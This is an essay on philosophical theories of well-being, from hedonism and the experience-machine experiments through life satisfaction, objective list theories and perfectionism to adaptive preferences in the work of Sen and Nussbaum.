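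We could avoid his conclusion by counting later centuries for less. If each century were worth half as much as the one before, an oyster that gained 1 unit in its first century would never reach a total of 2. But the oyster doesn't get bored, and it presumably doesn't remember its earlier centuries, so it is hard to see why the same pleasure should be worth less to it the thousandth time.

Mill's solution was to count the quality of pleasures as well as their intensity and duration. He held that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings are more valuable, as pleasures, than those of mere sensation, and that we can confirm this by asking people who know both kinds which they prefer. If a higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of a lower one, we can no longer give each life a single total, but must compare the higher pleasures first and use the lower ones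 only to break ties. Any life with some higher pleasures is then better than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, because the oyster has none.

The preferences of Mill's judges probably don't support such a strict ranking. People who love Shakespeare also leave the theatre to have dinner, and few of them would give up every physical comfort to read one more sonnet.

Critics have more often objected that Mill is no longer a hedonist. If reading Shakespeare is better because it is more pleasant, then intensity and duration should already account for that. If it is better because it is noble, as Mill sometimes suggests, then pleasantness is not the only thing that makes an experience good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the possible reply that nobility makes an experience more pleasant and that only the pleasantness makes it valuable. But it is unclear how nobility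 could do this. And if nobility merely adds to the amount of pleasure, a long enough oyster life will again be worth more than the human one.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's best-known example concerns whether anything besides pleasure is worth having. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks whether you would spend your life floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to your brain, while a machine made you think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would choose the experiences in advance, but once inside you would not know that you were in the tank. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, and the machine gives us only the experience of doing so.

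Nozick did not mention hedonism in his passage on the experience machine, but many philosophers have treated it as a refutation of hedonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* divides the argument into two inferences. Most people would refuse to plug in, and the best explanation is that they care about reality for its own sake. The best explanation for why they care is that contact with reality is good for them, though either explanation could be wrong.

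Desire theorists often claim to handle the experience machine better than hedonists do, since a woman who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by seeming to write one. But some people would gladly plug in. If all they want is the experiences, the actual-desire theory, like hedonism, implies that the machine is good for them, which most critics of hedonism deny.

### Changing the question

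Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's question to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand, and 66 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, as people do when they worry that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to others.

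Felipe De Brigard had already reversed Nozick's question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along, and whether they would want to leave it. There were three groups of 24. One was told nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Anyone who refuses Nozick's offer because reality matters greatly to her should presumably want to leave the machine, at least if her real life isn't in prison.

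Weijers instead changed Nozick's story one step at a time, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports the size of each effect. Removing distracting details lowered the share of people who chose reality by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger lowered it by another 12, and adding that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine lowered it by 12 more.

He also reported a newer test with American adults recruited online. They read a story in which the machine would supply improved versions of their friends and family, and he asked them what would be best for themselves, ignoring any effect on others. Another group read the same story, but were also told that their friends and family had all decided to enter machines of their own.

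| Question | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine? | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an undescribed real life? | 24 | 54% |
| Leave it for life as a rich artist? | 24 | 50% |
| Leave it for prison? | 24 | 13% |
| Should a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine enter for good? | 77 | 45% |
| Enter, in the newer test? | 140 | 58% |
| Enter, when friends and family have done so? | 101 | 32% |

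The percentages for De Brigard's groups come from The Chronicle of Higher Education. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13% who would leave for prison. This exaggerates his result, since almost nobody would leave a pleasant life for prison, whatever they thought about reality. The other two groups split about evenly, which is still far from the 84% who refused Nozick's machine, though with 24 people in a group, one person's answer changes the percentage by about four points.

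De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. He defends it again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), along with risk aversion. It fits the effect of supposing that the stranger is already half used to the machine. But Basil Smith pointed out that people who leave De Brigard's machine also lose everyone they know, and not wanting to lose them is not obviously a bias. A father who would not exchange his children for more entertaining ones is not mistaken about what is good for him.

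The newer test supports Smith. When the scenario put friends and family in their own machines, the share choosing reality fell from 58% to 32%. Weijers thinks that even the 58% figure weakens the machine as an argument against hedonism, because 42% said that plugging in would be best. But the test is also a problem for hedonists, because the machine offered convincing and improved company in both versions. Someone who stays out to keep her real family, when she would never notice the difference, cares about something besides her experiences.

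Two other studies help show how far to trust such answers. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would accept the experience machine, but 53% would accept a pill that made their experiences more pleasant. But the pill leaves people in contact with the world, so someone who cares a great deal about reality could still accept it. Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers are better than other people at thinking through the machine case. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had failed to imagine the case as described, for instance by refusing to ignore their dependents.

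A different approach is to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one spent in the machine. Nobody has to leave anything behind in this comparison. Shelly Kagan gives a more realistic example, similar to Judy and her ruined institution, of a deceived businessman who dies wrongly believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. Kagan finds it difficult to believe that the man's life went as well for him as hedonism implies.

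Richard Rowland asked people to choose between two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, only one of which was real. More than 90% chose the real life, but he did not let them answer that the lives were equally good. The result also faces what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain of hedonism, so even a person who is 95% sure that reality adds nothing has a reason to choose the real life. She gives up no pleasure, and there is a 5% chance that the real life is better. We can therefore infer little from her choice about how much she thinks reality is worth.

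These experiments weaken the argument from Nozick's original question, since people refuse his machine for many reasons besides a love of reality. They give less support to hedonism itself, which requires that reality add nothing to well-being. In every version except the prison case, about a third or more of the people still chose reality. Even those who chose the machine may have thought reality was worth something, but less than the pleasure on offer.

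### Why a hedonist would expect us to value reality

Hedonists can accept that most of us care about reality and explain why we would do so even if only pleasure were good for us. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it. A chess player who keeps checking whether she is having fun cannot become absorbed in the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we probably get more pleasure from reading, playing and other pursuits if we believe that they are valuable apart from the pleasure. Heathwood adds that we easily mistake a reliable source of pleasure for something good in itself. He credits Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) with the suggestion that believing things other than pleasure are valuable may have been an evolutionary advantage.

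This evolutionary explanation shows how we could have come to value contact with reality even if such contact did us no good in itself, but it is not evidence that it does us no good. Evolution presumably also gave us our fondness for pleasure, so the hedonist needs a reason to trust our belief that pleasure is good and distrust our belief that contact with reality is. She can say that we know directly how bad agony is because we have felt it. That seems a fair reason to trust our belief about agony, but it leaves open whether being deceived is also bad.

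Another of Feldman's versions of hedonism accommodates the critics by giving more weight to a pleasure when what the person is pleased about is true. If false pleasures counted for half, a life on the machine with 10,000 units of pleasure would be worth 5,000, and a real life with 8,000 would be better. This is the verdict Nozick wanted, but truth, like nobility, is not a kind of pleasantness, so the objection to Mill applies here too.

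### Satisfaction with life as a whole

Many social scientists who say they study happiness ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10, rather than measuring pleasure. Plant notes in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that most people can answer within thirty seconds, whereas going through the previous day and rating how each part felt takes about forty minutes. The question also lets people judge their lives by their own standards. Some philosophers go further and hold that well-being consists in this judgement.

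A person's judgement of how their life is going can differ a great deal from how it feels. Plant describes a painter who is poor, rejected and miserable, but thinks his life is going better than it would if he gave up and became an accountant. If he would be happier as an accountant, hedonism implies that he is wrong about his own good, while a life satisfaction theory implies that he is right.

In *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, Plant (2020) argues that the life satisfaction theory is really a desire theory. In discussing the drug addict, Parfit distinguished global desires, which are about one's life as a whole or a part of it considered as a whole, from local ones, such as the craving for this morning's injection. Each injection satisfies a strong craving, yet few people want to live as addicts, so counting only global desires gives a more believable verdict on the addict's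 life. Plant imagines someone with just two global desires, to run a marathon and to fall in love, which matter to her equally. If she has run the marathon but never fallen in love, she should be half satisfied with her life, because she judges her satisfaction by comparing the life she has with the life she wants.

Dan Haybron, a philosopher who studies happiness, thinks life satisfaction theories differ from desire theories because satisfaction is a state of mind, while a desire can be satisfied without the person's knowing it. Plant answers that both theories have versions that depend only on a person's state of mind and versions that don't. Heathwood's desire theory counts only what a person believes she has. L.W. Sumner, perhaps the leading defender of life satisfaction theories, says that a woman who is content only because she doesn't know her partner is unfaithful is not doing well.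 A remaining difference might be that people can be pleased with a marriage or career they never wanted, though they may well want it now, as Heathwood wanted the massage once it had started.

If the theories are the same, switching from measuring preferences to measuring life satisfaction does not avoid the problems of desire, because tastes still change. The painter might take the accounting job after all and come to prefer it, and a life satisfaction theorist would then have to decide which of his two judgments counts.

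A further problem is that if a person's own judgement settles how well her life is going, she can apparently make it go as well as possible just by judging that it is. Plant calls this automaximisation. Sumner requires the judgement to be informed and free of manipulation, but this does not help much, because someone could know all the facts and still decide that her life is perfect because Paris is the capital of France. Probably no one can come to believe such a thing at will, but people do lower their standards over time. If a prisoner learns to expect nothing and rates his life at 9, the theory implies that he is doing very well. Saying that he is better off because his new attitude has made him happier would mean accepting hedonism.

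The theory also has trouble with anyone who cannot judge a life as a whole. Dogs and babies feel pain and want things, but they presumably have no view of how their lives are going overall. Plant points out that if well-being consists in such a judgement, someone who sets fire to a dog has not made its life go worse. One reply is that well-being consists in happiness for animals and in life satisfaction for people. But our ancestors acquired the ability to judge their lives gradually, so at some point a parent and child with almost identical minds would have had two different kinds of well-being. The reply also has the odd implication that a toothache would be bad for a dog because it hurts, but bad for the dog's owner only if it lowered her opinion of her life.

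## What goes on an objective list, and what makes those things good?

Hedonists, desire theorists and life satisfaction theorists each try to explain a person's whole good by one thing. Objective list theorists think that several different things are good for people, whatever attitudes people have to them. This fits how people usually talk. When parents say what they hope for their children, they tend to mention health, friends, knowledge and some success, without trying to reduce these to a single value. But objective list theorists have to say which things belong on the list and what makes them good.

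### Six lists

Parfit meant his list only as an illustration. John Finnis drew up his in 1980 as part of a theory of natural law, a tradition that bases morality on the goods that fulfil human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* presents it alongside several other lists. Hooker also has a list, as do James Griffin in his book *Well-Being* (1986), Fletcher in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), and Reichlin in *The Desirability of the Good* (2025).

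- Parfit: moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty.
- Finnis: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (ordering one's own life sensibly), religion.
- Griffin: accomplishment, autonomy and the other conditions of living as an agent, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations.
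- Hooker: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge, autonomy.
- Fletcher: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue.
- Reichlin: friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, health.

Reichlin's claim that friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on every list is nearly right, but Fletcher leaves out knowledge and Finnis has no entry for achievement.

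Some of these differences are only about how to classify the same goods. Fletcher leaves out knowledge because he thinks that whenever it seems to benefit someone, she is really achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, so a separate entry would count the same benefit twice. Hooker leaves out beauty for a similar reason. If people can disagree about beauty without anyone being mistaken, as they can about whether a pear is delicious, then finding things beautiful benefits us only through the pleasure and other goods it brings. If beauty is a real quality of things, then appreciating it is a form of knowledge, which is already on his list. Whether play needs its own entry also depends on what else is listed. Finnis lists neither pleasure nor achievement, so he needs play to explain what is good about an afternoon of cards, while Hooker can explain it without a separate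 entry.

The disagreement about pleasure is more serious. Of the natural law lists in the encyclopedia, only Timothy Chappell's includes pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Some of the other writers follow Aristotle in thinking that pleasure isn't good apart from the activity a person enjoys. Some say that being free of pain does not complete or fulfil human nature, or that it is merely one form of inner peace. Yet everyone agrees that a person has a reason not to touch a hot stove, and it is hard to believe that a burn is bad for her only because it disturbs her inner peace. Hooker's example of Ajay raises the same problem for pleasure. Ajay's life stays the same except that he discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed. He seems slightly better off, though he has achieved and learned nothing important.

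Parfit and Fletcher count virtue as a benefit to the virtuous person, while Hooker's sympathy test counts against it. Reichlin omits virtue because virtuous people are too often unhappy. This is a strange reason for a list theorist to give, since someone who loses a job by being honest may have gained one good and lost others. Finnis includes religion, but if the benefit is harmony with God, it may be available only if God exists. If believers benefit whether or not God exists, the benefit may come from friendship or peace of mind.

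People can agree on a list without accepting objective list theory. Griffin thought a person's good consists in the fulfilment of informed desires, so he could treat his list as an account of what informed people want. Harsanyi expands Parfit's list to include physical comfort, economic security, suitable work, good health and the ordinary pleasures of life, and calls the result a list of basic human desires.

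### Do people want friends because friendship is good?

The main argument for objective list theory is that desire theorists have the explanation backwards. Crisp made this point with the wish to write a great novel, but friendship shows the steps more clearly. Someone asked why she wants a close friend will talk about trust, company and shared jokes. She is unlikely to mention her desire, because she takes those things to be her reasons for it. If wanting friendship were what made it good for her, those features would not have made it worth wanting beforehand, and she would be wrong about her own reasons. T.M. Scanlon argues this way about every "substantive good", his term for anything that makes a person's life better.

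The argument is weaker than it looks, because it starts from how things seem to the person who has the desire. Someone who wants a pear because it is delicious is also thinking about the pear and not about herself, yet its deliciousness depends on her tastes. Perhaps friendship is good for her in the same way, and she doesn't notice her own contribution. A list theorist can reply that we treat the two cases differently. A man who goes off pears isn't missing much, but if he stops wanting to see his friends during a depression, he probably won't decide after he recovers that they were worth nothing to him while he was depressed. That seems right, though an informed-desire theorist could agree and say that the depression had interfered with his judgement.

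Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that more than one thing belongs on the list. A hedonist can say that we want pleasure because it is good. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that if desire theorists are wrong that things are good because we desire them, the remaining debate is between hedonism and longer lists.

Harsanyi accepts Scanlon's point that, apart from impulses, we want things because we assume it will be good for us to have them. But he says we know from experience, our own or other people's, that it is good to have friends. They give us fellowship, emotional support, fun, practical help and new interests. He concludes that friendship is intrinsically valuable to us because we have a basic desire for it, which we share because of our common biology and psychology. His evidence is the case of the solitary creatures, for whom he thinks friendship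 would have no intrinsic value. He adds that science and history would have no intrinsic value for creatures who lacked curiosity and disliked intellectual effort.

Harsanyi is probably right about these creatures, but they differ from us in too many ways for the example to show that desire is what matters. They don't want company, but they can't enjoy it either, so a hedonist will agree that friendship would do them no good. A perfectionist will agree because companionship isn't part of their nature. A list theorist such as Fletcher can also agree, because he thinks friendship consists partly of affection for the friend, and creatures without such feelings could not have friends.

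To isolate the role of desire, Harsanyi needs a person who could enjoy friendship as much as anyone but doesn't want it. He discusses such people, and his view of them is close to a list theorist's. If knowledgeable people value a benefit highly and someone has no interest in it, Harsanyi thinks we can reasonably assume that better information would change his mind, unless some special disability prevents him from enjoying it.

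Harsanyi also argues that facts about an object can never fully explain why someone desires it, because the explanation must mention her own attitudes or dispositions. This is true, but explaining her desire is different from explaining the object's value. We have to mention a woman's eyes to explain why she sees a tree, but the tree does not depend on them. Harsanyi also speaks of needs and desires almost interchangeably, although a child can need sleep without wanting any. Someone who thought friendship was good because it met a human need would have an objective theory.

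The solitary creatures do show that a list for human beings need not suit every possible creature, so something about human beings must help explain why friendship is on it. Harsanyi thinks Scanlon has no way to explain this. By Harsanyi's account, Scanlon admitted that he could not say what makes his substantive goods valuable, and Harsanyi replies that this is only because Scanlon had ruled out the obvious answer.

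### Does a list need an explanation?

Harsanyi's complaint is one form of the charge that objective lists are arbitrary. If nothing explains why friendship and knowledge are good, a critic can ask why they are on the list and stamp collecting is not.

Andrew Moore (not the G.E. Moore who objected to the phrase "good for") replied in 2000 that "each good is its own good-maker". Friendship is good for people because it is friendship, and knowledge because it is knowledge. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, similarly denies that the goods on his list share any underlying feature. He sees no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with one basic good to a theory with several. He thinks demanding a common good-maker begs the question against anyone who believes in several.

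This is a fair answer to someone who assumes that all goods must have something in common, but it is less helpful for settling disputes about the list. A man who thought that counting grass belonged on the list could say that it was its own good-maker, and Moore's formula gives us no way to show that he was wrong.

Fletcher points out that other theorists face the same question. If we ask a hedonist why pleasure is good for people, or a desire theorist why getting what they want is good for them, it is not clear that either has much to say. In his words, "all explanation stops somewhere". He regards hedonism as just a list with one item.

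Fletcher has shown that having an unexplained starting point is no more a problem for list theorists than for their rivals. But he agrees that a deeper explanation is better if other things are equal, and his list has six unexplained items where a hedonist has one. The hedonist, however, must also defend the claim that nothing but pleasure is good for people, and leaving friendship off the list may be as arbitrary as including it. Fletcher adds that although desire theorists offer a deeper explanation, their theory implausibly implies that far too many things are good for us.

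### Human nature

Perfectionists argue that things belong on the list because they develop or exercise human nature. In the natural law tradition, what is good for an oak, a dog or a human being depends on the kind of thing it is. Friendship is good for us because we are social animals, and knowledge is good for us because we are thinking animals. This also accounts for Harsanyi's solitary creatures without appealing to their desires. Thomas Hurka and Richard Kraut have defended modern versions of this view.

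Aristotle's argument for this view starts from the premise that a thing's good lies in performing its characteristic activity well. For human beings, that activity is reasoning, and to reason well is to reason in accordance with the virtues. So a human being's good lies in virtuous activity. Crisp objects that the argument seems to confuse what makes someone a good example of a human being with what is good for that person. He could grant that a good example of a human being would be virtuous and still ask whether she would be better off with more pleasure, power or honour.

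Dale Dorsey and Gwen Bradford have both challenged perfectionists to say why anyone should accept that developing human nature is good for us. Pain illustrates the difficulty. A headache may stop someone from thinking clearly, but it would still be bad for her on a day when she had no thinking to do.

Perfectionists must also say which parts of human nature count. Human beings have always pursued power and prestige, and they are good at deceiving one another. If these are characteristic human activities, perfectionism seems to imply that it is good for people to be skilled tyrants and liars. A perfectionist can count only the capacities worth developing, such as reason and affection. But then she is relying on a prior judgement about what is worthwhile, and human nature no longer explains why those capacities are good.

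Reichlin has further reasons for not resting his list on perfectionism. Many perfectionists propose a single ideal of human life, such as the life of reason, whereas he thinks people can flourish with very different mixtures of goods, and even with one of them almost absent. Many also look for what is unique to humans, but some other animals have a good deal of friendship and rational agency, which presumably improve their lives as much as ours.

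William Lauinger offers a case that favours perfectionism. Suppose a friend defends you when others belittle you behind your back, and you never hear of it. This is an instance of friendship, so a list theorist apparently has to say that it benefits you, although it has no effect on you. A perfectionist can deny this, because you have not exercised any of your capacities. Reichlin answers that you do benefit, because if your friend had kept quiet, she would have been disloyal and you would have had only the appearance of a friendship. This is plausible, but it makes the list theorist's position resemble the desire theorist's claim that Judy lost something when her institution collapsed without her knowledge.

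### Reichlin's five conditions

Reichlin's alternative starts from Henry Sidgwick, who defined a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and she considered only her own existence. "Desirable" here means what people should desire, which may differ from what they do desire. Sidgwick himself went on to argue that only pleasure is desirable in this sense, so the definition does not favour a longer list. Reichlin adds that something is desirable if and only if it meets five conditions:

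1. Most people desire it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome and enjoy it, even if they did not want it beforehand.
3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing that it benefits them can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they had not particularly enjoyed it.

Many people want revenge, but it fails the third condition because the satisfaction soon fades. Reichlin suspects that pleasure fails it too, unless it comes from having one of the other goods. Friendship qualifies, and he mentions shy people who didn't want friends until someone persuaded them to try. Health is his best example of the last two conditions. A healthy person seldom thinks about her health or takes pleasure in it, but she sees how much it was worth when she falls ill.

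These conditions improve on saying that each good is its own good-maker, because we can use them to argue about particular cases. But they don't seem to be sufficient. Most people want to sleep well, enjoy it, take it for granted and miss it terribly when they can't, and someone who sleeps well for years has a fairly lasting satisfaction. Yet Hooker lists sleep, along with money and medicine, as something that is good only as a means. Reichlin insists that health is more than a means, but his conditions don't explain why sleep is different.

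The five conditions also don't separate stamp collecting from counting grass. Reichlin says collecting stamps can count as an achievement but counting blades of grass cannot. Most people want to do neither, so the first condition would exclude both. If we instead apply the conditions to achievement in general, the grass-counter has set himself a goal and reached it. A further requirement, that a goal have "a recognizable place in human life", excludes him, but the five conditions do not explain that requirement.

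The conditions refer so often to desire and satisfaction that Reichlin's theory may be one of those he rejects. He denies that it is a disguised form of hedonism. He thinks friendship makes life better even when it is hard work or means sharing a friend's grief. He also points to the emptiness people feel when a friendship ends, but a hedonist will find this weak evidence, since the emptiness is itself an unpleasant experience.

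Reichlin rejects the charge that he has returned to desire theory. He argues that a widespread desire for friendship is evidence that it is good but does not make it good. We can discount such evidence if people who get what they wanted are usually disappointed. He also relies on the considered judgements of ordinary people, whereas informed-desire theorists often appeal to an ideally rational person.

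This reply answers the charge but doesn't settle what makes the things on the list good. If the five conditions only reveal which things are good, something else must make them good. Reichlin says their desirability rests on basic features of human nature, which is close to perfectionism without its single ideal. If meeting the conditions makes something good, then a person's good does depend on attitudes, but on most people's rather than her own. A woman who loves painting could then become worse off merely because millions of strangers lost interest in art. Reichlin's conditions are more convincing as a way to find out what belongs on the list than as an explanation of why it belongs there.

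### Friendship against knowledge

A list tells us that friendship and knowledge are both good for people, but not how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Suppose that Anna's life scores 8 out of 10 for friendship and 3 for knowledge, while Beth's scores 5 and 7, and that they are otherwise alike. If *w* is the weight on friendship and 1 − *w* the weight on knowledge, then

Anna's total = 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*,

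Beth's total = 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*.

Anna is better off if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 7 − 2*w*, that is, if *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Weight on friendship | Weight on knowledge | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

We can't tell from the lists which row to use. Fletcher explicitly makes no claims about the relative importance of the items in his theory. He leaves open whether a large amount of any one good is enough for a good life, or whether some goods are indispensable. Heathwood thinks a complete theory would include principles for comparing the goods.

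Weights alone would not be enough, because adding up weighted scores assumes that each extra point of a good is worth the same. Hooker thinks that the more of a good someone has, the less she gains from a little more of it. A life full of achievement but without friends would benefit hugely from one friendship, and much less from one more achievement. He uses this to show that friendship isn't just a kind of achievement. A simple way to represent these diminishing returns is to replace each score with its square root. With a weight of 0.6 on friendship, this change moves Beth from behind Anna to just ahead of her, by 2.40 to 2.39.

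Finnis denies that an instance of one basic good can be more valuable than, less valuable than, or as valuable as an instance of another. He concludes that we must never destroy one instance to produce another, since that would make sense only if the good we produced were worth more.

On this view, Anna's and Beth's lives are not equally good, either. If they were, a slight improvement in one of Anna's friendships would make her life better than Beth's, but if friendship and knowledge are incommensurable, it need not. The two goods may be incommensurable in lives as different as theirs, but this is hard to accept as a general rule, because a woman who gave up all her friends to learn one more fact about the history of her street would surely have made a bad exchange.

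Desire theorists have an advantage here, since they can get the weights from the person herself. If Anna cares more than twice as much about her friends as about learning, that determines how much each is worth to her. Reichlin allows something similar when he says that people can prioritize the items differently. But if Anna's priorities fix the weights, then how well her life is going depends partly on what she wants. And if she gives knowledge no weight, it does her no good, which is what list theorists set out to deny. They could set a minimum weight for each item, but they would then need a reason for choosing that minimum.

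Even without weights, the theory can rank some lives. A life that scores 8 for friendship and 7 for knowledge is better than Anna's or Beth's on any positive weights. People also compare such goods without a formula, as when someone decides whether to take a well-paid job far from her friends. It would be surprising if all these decisions were arbitrary, but a list theorist who says they can be right or wrong needs to explain what makes them so.

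### How could we know what belongs on a list?

Fletcher proposes two tests. To test whether something is missing from a list, we imagine two people with the same amounts of everything on it, and then give one of them the extra thing. If she now seems better off, that is some evidence that it belongs. To test whether an item should come off, we make the kind of comparison Hooker made for achievement. If more of the item seems to leave a person no better off, that is some evidence against it. Neither result is conclusive, since we may be thinking of what the item leads to, or counting something already on the list under another name.

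The tests are hard to apply, as the example of knowledge shows. Fletcher classes it under achievement and virtue, but Hooker observes that people sometimes acquire important knowledge that they never sought. Suppose a woman learns from an old neighbour that her late father had forgiven her for leaving home. She wasn't trying to find out, and it took no skill. If she seems better off, knowledge may deserve its own entry on the list. But she is probably also relieved, so we need to compare her with a woman who is equally relieved by the same story, but for whom it is false. Many people will think the first woman better off, much as Kagan thought his businessman worse off for being deceived. A hedonist will suspect that their judgment is still influenced by the usual advantages of knowing the truth.

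Crisp thinks that in the end we can rely only on reflective judgement, or intuition. Hedonists and desire theorists also depend on judgements about cases and principles, so this is not a special weakness of objective lists. Argument is still useful, because it can help people see that an intuition is mistaken.

Natural law theorists have tried to explain where such judgements come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural law describes two interpretations of Thomas Aquinas. In the first, we learn what is good for people by studying human nature and working out what would fulfil it. This needs a principle that takes us from facts about human beings to conclusions about their good, and it can hardly explain how people who have never studied human nature know that friendship is good. In the second, people already pursue life, knowledge and friendship, and grasp directly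 that these are good when they reflect on this. That accounts for ordinary people's knowledge, but people pursue power and prestige just as persistently. Each approach might correct the other. For example, if a theory of human nature gave us independent grounds for thinking that domination harms the person who dominates, we could leave power off the list without assuming that it doesn't belong there.

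### Two meanings of "objective"

A person can accept an objective list without believing that moral facts are independent of all minds, because the list only has to be independent of the attitudes of the person who benefits. She could hold that friendship is good even for a man who doesn't want it, and also believe that in saying so she is expressing her own attitudes, or that the truth of such claims depends on what human beings would agree to. If Reichlin's five conditions make things good, his list is objective only in this sense, since it would be independent of any one person's desires but not of everybody's.

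Thomas Hobbes built a theory of natural law on desire. He thought the desire for self-preservation dominates all others in human beings, so he treated self-preservation as a good for everyone. Few people now believe this desire is so dominant, but his theory shows that a good can be universal and still depend on what people want.

Conversely, a desire theorist can believe that moral facts are independent of minds. Desires exist only in minds, but she may think it a fact, whatever anyone feels about it, that people are better off when their desires are satisfied. Fletcher notes that someone who thinks the natural world is all there is can be a hedonist or a list theorist, and Reichlin believes his own list is compatible with that view. So being suspicious of values that exist apart from all minds is not by itself a reason to prefer desire theory to a list.

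## Can something be good for a person who does not want it?

Objective list theorists have to answer yes. If friendship is good for people whatever their attitudes to it, then it is good for a man who has no interest in friends. The best reason to answer no is the resonance constraint. In the standard statement of it, Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that whatever is good in itself for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He thought denying this would leave us with "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

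### Goods that leave a person cold

Heathwood supports the constraint with a story about Henry, who reads a philosophy book that recommends knowledge as one of the basic goods of life. Henry wants a good life, so he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He has no use for this knowledge, isn't glad to have it, and never will be. Heathwood expects us to agree that Henry gained nothing. If a list theorist responds by taking knowledge off the list, Heathwood can tell a similar story about another item. Someone might move to a state with fewer laws to have more freedom, and find that she doesn't care about the extra freedom.

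Knowing facts about insects is a weak test case, since even a list theorist may think it is worth little. Suppose instead that a woman understands why the stars shine, has written an important book and runs her own life, but none of this means anything to her. She isn't depressed, and she is enthusiastic about crosswords. Some people will say that the book makes her life a little better, though few would say that her life is very good for her.

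Some other goods on the usual lists, such as love, require some favourable attitude from the person who has them. Richard Arneson imagined Samantha, who loves someone and is loved in return, but has no favourable attitude to the relationship. Reichlin replies that unless she endorses it in some way, she doesn't really love the other person. So the constraint is mainly a problem for goods such as knowledge and achievement. Reichlin expects most people to come to value these once they have them, but he accepts that a few reasonable people never will.

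How much the constraint rules out depends on how we read "rational and aware". Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want for his actual self, and a fully informed Henry might want the actual Henry to learn entomology even if the actual Henry never takes an interest in it. Crisp argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a desire theorist cannot accept this result, because giving Henry knowledge he doesn't want satisfies no desire. A theory that says he benefits anyway is an objective list theory that uses imaginary desires to identify what belongs on the list.

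Requiring an actual attitude causes different problems. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo examines Dale Dorsey's strict version of this requirement, on which something is good for a person only if she has the right sort of valuing attitude towards that very thing. Babies and cats do not seem able to value anything, yet a happy baby is surely better off than a miserable one. A woman might also spend her life eating, dancing and playing, and enjoy all of it without valuing enjoyment. The strict version implies that her life goes no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall.

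Fanciullo proposes a weaker constraint, that something is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling connected with it. The feeling need not be about the good itself. A man who places no value on friendship may still feel affection and delight in his friends' company, so friendship can be good for him. Henry's entomology still fails to meet the constraint, as it should if Heathwood is right about him. This seems the most plausible form of the constraint, but it does little to support desire theory over its rivals, because a list theorist can satisfy it by listing only things that involve such a feeling.

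### Peter and his critics

Harsanyi gives a different reason to answer no when he defends Peter, who chose history over mathematics. He objects that a critic of Peter's choice would be imposing her own values on him without rational grounds. He thinks a person's preferences can be evaluated only by that person's own informed preferences and by the interests of other people that morality protects. He says it is hard even to imagine the logical structure of an argument for any other standard.

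The charge of groundlessness is persuasive in Peter's case partly because he has thought about two good careers, so a critic would have to show that mathematics is better than history. Someone who thinks a girl is missing something because her village has no school has less to prove, even if the girl has never wanted to go to school.

### People who have learned to want little

The best case for answering yes comes from adaptive preferences. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or custom has made content. Sen cannot believe that this person is doing well just because he is satisfied. Desire is no better a guide to how well someone is doing, because people who expect disappointment limit their desires to what they can get. In Sen's examples, a battered slave, a destitute man without hope and a "tamed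 housewife" may all get the little they still want. Sen adds that someone who does not desire a thing beyond her means may only lack hope, and might value it highly if she could think about it without fear.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women have to put up with such things. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest or waste time wishing things were different. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water did not think their conditions were unhealthy. In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) mentions others in Nussbaum's work who had no teachers and did not mind, or who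 accepted that women are owed less education and health care than men.

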